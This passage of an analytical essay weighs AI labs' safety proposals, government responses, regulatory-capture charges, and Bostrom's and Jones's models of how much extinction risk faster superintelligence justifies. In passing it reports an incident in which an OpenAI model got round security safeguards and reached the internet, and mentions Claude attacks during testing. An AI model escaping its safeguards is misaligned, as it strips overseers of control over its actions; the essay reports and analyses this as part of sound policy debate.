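OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They argue that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each capability threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing. OpenAI would locate the thresholds by combining other tests with perplexity, a measure closely related to the pretraining loss that Pachocki had proposed.

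Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied or what would happen to a company that didn't. Altman and Brockman rely on agreement between companies, while Amodei wants a law.

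It is hard to tell how much of this proposal OpenAI owes to Anthropic. Pachocki had presented its underlying idea on 22 November, before Amodei's second essay, and Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a shared one, so ideas were moving in both directions. OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* connects the pause to an incident in which one of OpenAI's models got round security safeguards and reached the internet. That incident may have done more to change OpenAI's behaviour than anything Anthropic wrote.

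### How governments responded

Anthropic's best evidence that it can influence governments comes from the American states. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the company helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, whatever they think of Anthropic. When he wrote this in June 2026, he considered transparency insufficient and wanted a system like the one for aircraft, with compulsory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government power to block dangerous models.

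The White House was much less receptive. On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026). WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, feared emergency legislation would make the US lose the race to China. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to stop pretending they needed permission.

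Two weeks later the White House produced its voluntary accord. Amodei signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman, Musk and Huang, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, which resembles the first step of Amodei's plan. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or standard method of testing, so a company could choose a lenient auditor or method. Amodei also welcomed a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.

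The essay probably had some effect on the accord, given the timing and the resemblance. The summer's hacking incidents and an approaching election in which voters were worried about AI very likely affected it too. Trump accepted a version of Amodei's plan that nobody can enforce and that leaves out the main thing Amodei had asked for, a limit on speed.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think Anthropic's influence on the law is itself the problem. Regulatory capture happens when a company or an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests, often by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) quotes Sacks accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks made a similar charge after the September essay. In October 2026 somebody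 leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and a senior Anthropic lobbyist publicly promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

The economist Alex Tabarrok replies, according to UA.News, that real capture usually takes years and happens in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and most of them distrust the industry. Amodei's proposals also count against the charge. A company trying to escape strict state laws would want a federal law to replace them, but in November he asked for one that lets states go further. Sacks suspected that the companies feared lawsuits over cyberattacks, but Amodei doesn't want compliance with the new rules to be a defence against such lawsuits. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly called for lighter burdens on smaller companies that are not at the frontier. A waiting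 period for unusually powerful models would most burden the company with the best model, which is often Anthropic.

Trump's own objection conflicts with the charge that Anthropic wants rules to protect its profits. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into bankruptcy. If the rules would do that, they are a poor way to protect profits.

Companies could still capture the regulation through its details. In June Amodei proposed compulsory testing for models above some threshold of computing power. Such a rule would miss a dangerous model if a company had trained it efficiently enough to stay below the threshold. He later preferred thresholds based on capability, which would avoid this problem if the agency could measure capability well. Mowshowitz adds that companies can write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much, and that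 Anthropic already has one safety framework for California and another for its own use. These problems are good reasons for legislators to have independent experts write the rules, but weak reasons to have no rules, because a law can benefit the company that proposed it and still make everyone safer.

### Talent and money drawn into the race

A good reputation for safety also helps a company build more powerful AI. Some of the recruits who spread word of Anthropic's good practices presumably make its models more capable. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, the largest such sale in history. Investors were surely drawn more by its fast growth than by its safety record, but the money will still pay for frontier development. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, extra resources make a crowded race more dangerous.

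Amodei writes that a leading company can do more to improve how the others behave, but he acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards both superintelligence and better safety practices. He considers this a bad trade-off because even the best practices available fall far short of what superintelligence would require.

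Carlsmith also worries that if so many safety researchers work at one company, they may come to think alike, hesitate to criticise their employer and leave other institutions short of staff. He also worries that cautious people who join may give the public more confidence in the company than they have themselves, and he published his doubts partly to prevent this.

A small acceleration can cancel a substantial improvement in safety. Suppose the industry's extinction risk would be 20% without the careful company, and the company's example cuts it to 16%. If competition from the company also leaves everyone less time for safety work, and this raises the risk by a quarter, the total is back to 20%. Nobody has measured either effect. So far, Anthropic can point to state transparency laws, evaluators with incomplete access and a voluntary accord. These gains are real, but they seem too modest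 to justify frontier development if Anthropic speeds up the race a lot. Someone who thinks the race would go almost as fast without Anthropic can reasonably judge them worth having.

Influence can also be a reason to stop. One reader of Carlsmith's essay asked when Anthropic should leave the race, and quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who works there but was speaking only for himself. Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he could not tell what it wanted, his decision would depend on what stopping would achieve. Governments and rivals might act on the announcement, or they might dismiss it and carry on. They are more likely to take it seriously if the company is influential, so a developer that justifies building by its influence should be more willing than others to stop.

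## Cures and longer lives for people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day. Without large advances in medicine, almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century, whatever happens with AI. If advanced AI could prevent many of these deaths, delaying it would also mean more deaths. Someone can therefore accept that AI might kill everyone and still want companies to build it, for the sake of people who would otherwise die of cancer or old age.

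In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker calls extinction "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen", and suggests that if death itself is what is bad, its timing matters little. But medicine mostly postpones death, so if timing mattered little, most cures would matter little too. A better version of the argument counts the years of life people stand to gain and lose.

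### What Amodei expects from medicine

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after it becomes comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks the benefits could include eliminating most infectious diseases, preventing genetic ones, greatly reducing deaths from cancer and perhaps doubling the human lifespan.

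Amodei reasons that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, usually by giving scientists a new way to measure or alter living things. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that comes from a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that hundreds of such discoveries remain for someone clever enough to make the connection, and that AI could make them at least ten times as fast. He means an AI that does a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and telling robots or people how to run them.

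Amodei doubts that even this AI could do a century's work in one year, because cells take time to grow and animal experiments take months. He is more hopeful about clinical trials, which he thinks are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. He notes that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months. Drugs for ageing are harder to test, since nobody can tell in nine months whether a drug adds decades to people's lives. Amodei accepts that researchers would need a faster way to test them.

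He calls his predictions guesses, and he does not work out how much extinction risk these benefits would justify.

### The break-even risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped persuade many people that AI could cause extinction, attempts that calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only what happens to people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will die soon without the operation. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

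His simplest model has only two options, building superintelligence now or never building it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. This is roughly global life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age, which is a little over 30. If superintelligence goes well, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If p is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when:

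(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true when p is below 34/35, or about 97%.

The break-even risk depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the break-even risk would be 33%. If it doubled the human lifespan, as Amodei thinks possible, the average person would gain about 73 years and the break-even risk would be about 65%.

A risk can break even in expected years of life and still be unacceptable. At a 90% risk, the average person could expect 140 more years, but that figure averages a 10% chance of living for 1,400 years with a 90% chance of dying immediately. Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin to double their remaining life or die on the spot. In a reply to a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on the basis of this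 model.

### Waiting for AI to become safer

A developer could also build superintelligence later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year while people continue to die of other causes. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best delay is 8.1 months. If it starts at 50% and falls by only a hundredth each year, the best choice is to launch immediately.

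In the 20% case, waiting a year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But in the model, 2.5% of people die during that year. Each of them would have had an 80% chance of a very long life, so their deaths amount to a loss of about 2 points, which cancels out the gain. As the risk falls, each further year of research removes less of it, and waiting soon stops being worthwhile. In the 50% case, waiting a year lowers the risk by only half a point, while the deaths amount to a loss of 1.25 points. The longest delays come when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow but useful progress.

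The model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its annual death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year among the world's eight billion people. The real number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.8%. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many of the deaths early, because most people die old. With a rate of 0.8%, the same formula gives a best delay of about 11 years in the 20% case instead of eight months. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the death rate will rise as today's population ages.

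About 62 million people die each year, and AI would not prevent every death, so a one-year delay would lead to at most about 62 million extra deaths. An extinction risk of 0.8 percentage points amounts to about the same number of expected deaths. A one-year delay would therefore save more of today's people than it would lose if extra safety work in that year cut the extinction risk by more than about 0.8 points, for example from 10% to below about 9.2%. If Amodei is right about how much an extra year or two could achieve, the hope of cures is a reason to slow down, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

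### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adjusts the model for people who care less about a year of life the further away it is. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, distant centuries count for almost nothing. The 1,400 years are then worth about as much as 33 years at full value, and the 40 years about as much as 18. The break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%, so launching at once no longer makes sense in the 50% case, and the best delay becomes 29 years.

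Life after superintelligence might be better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 72% and the best choice would be to launch at once in both cases. Making it a thousand times better would change the results less than one might expect, because people can enjoy it only if they survive the launch.

Finally, ten extra years probably matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics of how quickly extra life loses value, under which doubling the years a person can expect to live makes them only about 67% more valuable in total. People then have more reason to protect the years they already expect, so the best delays get longer again.

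Each row in the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. Bostrom gives the delays and the risks in the last row, and the other risks follow from his formulas.

| Assumption added | Best delay, 20% risk falling 10% a year | Risk at launch | Best delay, 50% risk falling 1% a year | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety improves during the delay | 8.1 months | 19% | None | 50% |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 2.6 years | 15% | 29.1 years | 37% |
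| Life becomes twice as good | None | 20% | None | 50% |
| Extra life has diminishing value | 1.1 years | 18% | 4.4 years | 48% |

In the 50% case, the best delay ranges from zero to 29 years under the same assumptions about AI safety. The difference comes entirely from how people value distant years and how good they expect life to become. Bostrom advises against focusing too much on the exact numbers, which seems right. The delays are also probably too short, because they all rely on the inflated death rate.

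### The old, the young and the worse off

The averages hide large differences between people. In the model without discounting, someone with 8 years left would want an immediate launch in the 20% case, but someone with 60 years left would do best to wait about four years. With 3% discounting, the break-even risk is about 80% for the older person and 34% for the younger one.

Bostrom thinks that counting a benefit for more when it goes to someone worse off favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose, and many of them would not live to see a later launch. Populations in poor countries are younger, but Bostrom says people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. He does not calculate how much this weighting would shorten the delay.

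Giving priority to the worse off might not shorten the best delay at all, depending on who counts as worse off. The young could, because a 20-year-old killed by AI would lose most of the normal life that an 80-year-old has already had. Bostrom considers an extreme version, which he calls the "full cup" view, on which living much beyond 70 adds little value. He accepts that it would make the best delay significantly longer, because the young would bear most of the loss if AI went wrong. He rejects the view because old age seems unattractive mainly when it brings illness and loneliness, and superintelligence might cure the illness and keep people's friends alive. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

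The study is good evidence that old people want to keep living. But someone can agree that living through one's eighties is valuable and still think that a child's chance of reaching 70 should come before anyone's chance of reaching 1,000.

The benefit to poor people also depends on whether they could get the treatments. One reader of Bostrom's paper suggested that perhaps only billionaires would live for 1,400 years. The average could be misleading even if the treatments reached many more people than that. If one person in ten lived for another 1,400 years and everyone else for 40, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77%, but nine people in ten would face that risk without gaining any extra years. Amodei is more optimistic because new medicines have usually reached patients once developed, though he recognises that ensuring wide access would be a challenge.

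### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's later models separate the time it takes to develop AGI from any pause before its developers put it into wide use. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and cuts it to about 10%.

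Suppose AGI would normally take another five years to develop, with the risk falling by 5% a year in the meantime. Developers who took the full five years would then do best to pause for about nine months, and would launch with a risk of about 9%. If they could reach AGI immediately and then paused for 1.3 years, they would launch about four and a half years sooner, with a risk of about 10%. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have AGI and be ready to slow down before deploying it.

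Safety tests could improve the strategy by letting developers decide when to launch based on the results, instead of fixing the length of the pause in advance. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing allows an earlier launch at slightly higher risk. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

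Bostrom's models put all the danger from superintelligence at the moment of launch. This is a serious weakness because a catastrophe could also happen during testing, as the Claude attacks of 2026 did on a small scale. Developers would then need to slow down before they had AGI, and they might not know exactly when they were about to reach it. Bostrom also assumes the burst of safety progress, and his rates are only illustrative.

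Rivals could also cut the pause short. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead to take extra precautions, partly because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that any lead is only a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would probably require an agreement. Racing to AGI would make that agreement harder to reach.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. It could push research into secret military projects, or require so much surveillance that it encouraged totalitarian government. A temporary pause could also become permanent and deprive everyone of the benefits of advanced AI. He does not estimate how likely any of these is, and he accepts that calls for a pause might do some good even if they failed, for example by attracting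 money for safety research.

### How much risk greater wealth would justify

Bostrom's models combine longer life with better life, but the Stanford economist Charles Jones separates the value of longer lives from the value of greater wealth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his first model, every year of using AI makes people 10% richer and carries a 1% risk of extinction. He made up these numbers to illustrate the trade-off.

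Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain from the AI. But as they get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra money. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because a 1% risk then cancels out the gain.

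How soon they reach that point depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. People would then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If the value falls faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% total risk of extinction. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, it would cost them 12% of their consumption from the start, and they shouldn't use the AI at all under either assumption.

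With a coefficient of 2, even unlimited wealth would not justify a large risk. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American life today is 6, infinite consumption would raise wellbeing only to 7. People who already live well would lose much more by dying than they could gain by getting richer. The very poor have more to gain, and Jones notes that they would be more willing to gamble.

The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also lengthens lives. In Jones's second model, AI carries a one-time risk of extinction when people start using it, and it raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The highest acceptable risk is 4.9% with a coefficient of 2 and 1.9% with a coefficient of 3. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, these limits rise to 29% and 26.5%. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does, because people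 are trading one risk of death for another. With Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate makes the future about a third more valuable, which alone justifies a 25% risk.

The present-benefit argument therefore depends on AI greatly extending life. If AI mainly made people richer, even a 5% risk would be too high in the second model with either coefficient. If AI doubled lifespans, Bostrom's simple comparison with 3% discounting would give a break-even risk of about 29%, close to Jones's figure and far below 97%.

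Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting while that research lowers the risk. His model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and he grants that this could reduce the acceptable risk. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Houlden extended the model to include pauses. In 2025, Houlden corrected an error in his code and found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

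### What people want besides a longer life

Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's calculation leaves out much of what people care about. He thinks most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, though he doesn't cite a survey. Still, people who want their children to grow up, or humanity to continue after their own deaths, have reasons to avoid extinction beyond how long they themselves will live.

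Bostrom argues that people's concerns for their families roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want to delay advanced AI for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want to hurry it for their grandparents' sake. He told a reader that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has left for possible future work. But many people alive today have this wish, so even an argument that considers only them has a reason to include it.

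Including concern for future generations could make a large difference. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt Bostrom's basic model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. People could still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and by the model's formula the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. The reader found that the optimal delay was at least four years for all the risks and rates of progress in Bostrom's table. Giving up those years of life achieves nothing if safety research makes no progress, but otherwise a modest concern for humanity's future outweighs most of the case for speed.

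In the same 20% case, a shorter delay of three years would lower the risk to under 15%, and people's life expectancy would be less than 1% lower than with the best delay.

Another reader argued that if every earlier generation had taken this gamble on immortality, humanity would probably be extinct by now. The comparison is not exact, because earlier generations had no realistic prospect of defeating ageing, but it still matters how good that prospect is today. When a reader objected that the 1,400 years looked arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that it was "picked somewhat arbitrarily". He said he chose it to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is quite high, and that his later models, which include discounting and diminishing returns, depend on it less. In those models he still assumes that superintelligence would sharply reduce death rates, and neither he nor Amodei has shown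 that it could.

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations and treats the date of superintelligence as something a single decision-maker could set. He also told a reader that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible moral view. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions after others had acted on them. He especially worries that Amodei will read the paper as encouragement, and he objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

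Häggström's complaint is a fair criticism of how Bostrom presents his results. The paper's summary says that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", and it compares superintelligence to surgery without repeating that this holds only on one moral view. Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper misleadingly. The calculations are still useful to someone who rejects the moral view behind them, because they show how much of the case for speed depends on ignoring everyone not yet born.

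### Cures from narrower AI

The strongest alternative to racing for superintelligence is to use less dangerous AI to look for cures. AlphaFold can do little besides predict the shapes of proteins, yet its creators won a Nobel Prize for it. Amodei cites it as evidence that AI can solve biological problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But he expects most of the acceleration in biology to come from AI that can do everything a biologist does.

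If narrower AI, or medicine without AI, soon halved the death rate, the average person would have 80 more years to live instead of 40. In Bostrom's simplest model, the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to 94%, because 80 years is still tiny compared with the 1,400 he assumes if advanced AI succeeds. But the best delay would be longer, because fewer people would die while waiting. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay would rise from eight months to about six and a half years, lowering the risk at launch from 19% to 10%.

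Bostrom agrees that a medical breakthrough could justify a much longer wait. He thinks that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years' time, when it would be much safer. But he doubts that large reductions in deaths will come quickly, because new treatments have to pass trials and then reach billions of people. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates the likelihood of a breakthrough without superintelligence, although he says one would greatly change his results. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as a reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

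Readers also suggested cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If it worked, the deaths of people during a delay might not be permanent. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but almost nobody signs up for them.

Developers would still have to keep people from using narrower AI to make biological weapons. But such AI would be less likely to escape human control if it could not hack computers or do AI research. Nobody knows whether the virtual biologist Amodei describes could be that limited. Designing and running experiments might require most of the general abilities that make advanced AI dangerous.

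A limit on training stronger models would not stop laboratories from using existing ones to look for drugs. Amodei himself expects experiments and trials to slow even very intelligent AI at first. If laboratories already have more promising treatments than they can test, a year's delay in building stronger models would delay cures by less than a year.

The argument also gives a single company less reason to build than it gives the industry as a whole. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals continued, cures would be delayed only by as much as Anthropic had been speeding up the field. A two-month delay would cause at most about 10 million deaths, equivalent to raising extinction risk by about 0.13 percentage points. Even a small effect on safety could outweigh that, so the company's decision would depend mainly on whether AI would be safer or more dangerous without it.

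## Future generations and protection from other catastrophes

Bostrom's case for building superintelligence soon is based only on the interests of people who already exist. On an impersonal view, people who might come to exist also count, so extinction would be bad both because it would kill eight billion people and because it would prevent a long future. More than twenty years ago, Bostrom concluded that this view gives us reason not to hurry, even though hurrying could bring a better future sooner.

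### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many possible lives are lost while starlight goes unused. It supposes that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes ours, which has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each star supported ten billion people, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers powered by the stars could run conscious minds, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second. Bringing the necessary technology forward by one second would then seem to do more good than almost anything else a person could do.

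A delay loses only the beginning of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the galaxies stay usable for a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total. One percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it on average, as much as a delay of ten million years. Bostrom puts the figure at over 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. He concludes that utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, should put safety before speed whenever the two conflict. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Astronomical waste* notes that many writers now use that phrase for the loss from extinction rather than from delay.

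The argument holds even without space travel. If humanity could expect only a million more years on Earth, avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk would still be worth a delay of 10,000 years. But the argument depends on distant lives counting about as much as present ones. If each year counted for 1% less than the one before, a one-year delay would be about as bad as one percentage point of risk. But a life 500 years from now would then count for less than 1% of a life today, merely because of its date.

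Greater wealth for future people is also a weak reason to hurry. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), much as in Jones's model, a planner with risk aversion above 1 tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who counts only existing people should give more weight to speed, so that those people live to see the benefits. His 2026 paper therefore applies a different moral view rather than reversing his earlier conclusion.

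### AI as protection from other dangers

The best reply to *Astronomical Waste* is that its reasoning is right but waiting is not safe. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity while developers were still working on alignment. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests that aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war, counter new bioweapons and foresee the consequences of major decisions. If it ended most of these dangers for good, building it could make extinction less likely overall, even counting the risk from AI.

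Whether building superintelligence would lower the total risk of extinction depends on how the risks from AI and from other catastrophes build up over time. *State vs. step risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, separates the risk of being in a dangerous situation (state risk) from the risk of moving into a new one (step risk). State risk adds up over the years, so an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes once, at the transition, and generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes. With a state risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century, about the same as if it built superintelligence with a one-time 10% risk of extinction. Over a thousand years of that state risk, the chance of survival falls to 37%.

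In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that stopping technological progress is not safe if risky technology already exists. In their simplest model, the danger depends only on how advanced technology is, and faster progress takes humanity through the dangerous levels sooner. If a dangerous period carries a yearly risk of 0.1%, getting through it in 25 years instead of 50 cuts the total risk from 4.9% to 2.5%. Growth also makes societies richer, so they will pay more for safety. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, cites their work as a reason going faster may be safer.

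Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work supports faster technological progress in general better than it supports racing to build superintelligence. An earlier version considers speeding up every area of technology together. Better vaccines, for instance, reduce the yearly risk of catastrophe without adding a one-time risk anywhere near as large as the one AI developers describe. When the danger comes from developing something new, they find that going faster could raise or lower the total risk.

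They also show that if a permanent halt left the yearly risk constant, humanity would eventually die out. Someone who cares about the long future therefore has a strong reason not to give up advanced AI forever, unless something else can lower the yearly risk. This is not an objection to waiting ten or even fifty years.

### How much a delay has to achieve

Let b be the yearly risk of extinction from everything except advanced AI, and suppose that aligned superintelligence would end that risk. Delaying superintelligence by D years then adds an extinction risk of about b × D. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that.

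Suppose advanced AI would prevent other catastrophes that carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. To justify a ten-year delay, AI risk would have to fall by about one percentage point. A developer who puts AI risk at 10% should therefore wait if ten years of safety work would bring it below about 9%. If the yearly risk from other catastrophes is 0.5%, the delay has to bring AI risk down to about 5%. If it is 1%, the delay has to remove nearly all of the AI risk.

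This rule slightly overstates the cost of waiting, because a catastrophe during the delay makes no difference in cases where AI would have killed everyone anyway. The exact condition is:

(1 − b)<sup>D</sup> × (1 − AI risk after the delay) > 1 − AI risk now

In the first example, it requires a cut of 0.9 points instead of 1. The rule overstates the harm of waiting by much more if superintelligence would end only some of the other dangers. If it ended half of them, the delay would need to achieve only half the cut.

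Binder's 2021 model, summarised in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the same trade-off to find the best launch date. Developers should wait until another year of safety work would reduce AI risk by only about enough to offset the harm of waiting that year. The table applies this to an AI risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year.

| Yearly risk from other causes (b) | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
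|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 51 years | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| 1% | 8 years | 8.7% |

With the same 20% risk and the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom's first timing model for existing people gave a best delay of eight months. Most of the difference comes from deaths from old age, which are a strong reason against delay for the present generation but don't threaten humanity's survival.

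A planner who cares about humanity's future could still accept more than a tiny risk from AI if safety research were slow. If AI risk fell by only 3% of its current level each year, and other catastrophes posed a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, the best time to launch would be when AI risk reached about 3%. Waiting longer would add more risk from other catastrophes than it removed from AI.

A self-interested government would accept more risk. If it saw a 1% chance each year that a war would destroy it, it would use 1% for b, even if humanity as a whole faced only 0.1%. It would launch at a risk of 8.7%, more than nine times the level best for humanity, and 21 years too early. Sharing a new safety technique with such a government could backfire. If the technique cut the risk from 12% to 8%, the government might launch immediately instead of waiting and perhaps joining an agreement to wait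 longer.

Companies have a similar incentive to accept too much risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals who would both suffer from a catastrophe. A social planner counts both losses, but a company that considers only its own loss ignores half the total. If future generations count, the planner's total also omits nearly everyone who would be harmed.

### Estimates of the yearly risk

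The fullest set of forecasts comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people estimated the chances of various catastrophes. About half were experts in relevant fields, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The typical superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes and 0.38% from AI. Experts gave 6% from all causes, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and AI experts gave 3% from AI. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, compares these forecasts with those of the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated about 17% in total and 10% from AI over a century.

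Subtracting the AI figure from the total and dividing by the number of years gives a rough value for b.

| Source | Risk from causes other than AI | Yearly risk (b) | Cut in AI risk needed to justify a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.6% by 2100 | 0.008% | 0.08 points |
| Experts | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 0.4 points |
| Ord | 6.7% over a century | 0.07% | 0.7 points |

All three values are below the 0.1% in the first example. Even on Ord's figures, the extra two years that Amodei hopes for would offset the added danger from other causes if they cut AI risk by 0.14 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.86%. If one company's exit delayed superintelligence by two months, the added danger would be about 0.01 percentage points. Protection from other catastrophes therefore gives a single company hardly any reason to keep building, unless its exit would make AI itself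 more dangerous.

These estimates are very uncertain. Ord counts anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, while the tournament counted only disasters that leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The experts' total and AI figures come from different groups, so subtracting one from the other is crude. The superforecasters' estimates for nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters total only 0.09%, which leaves most of their 0.6% unexplained.

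It is also unclear whose forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters' accuracy on questions that have since been resolved had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risk. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. That is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of risk from AI, but it is little evidence about their estimates for nuclear war.

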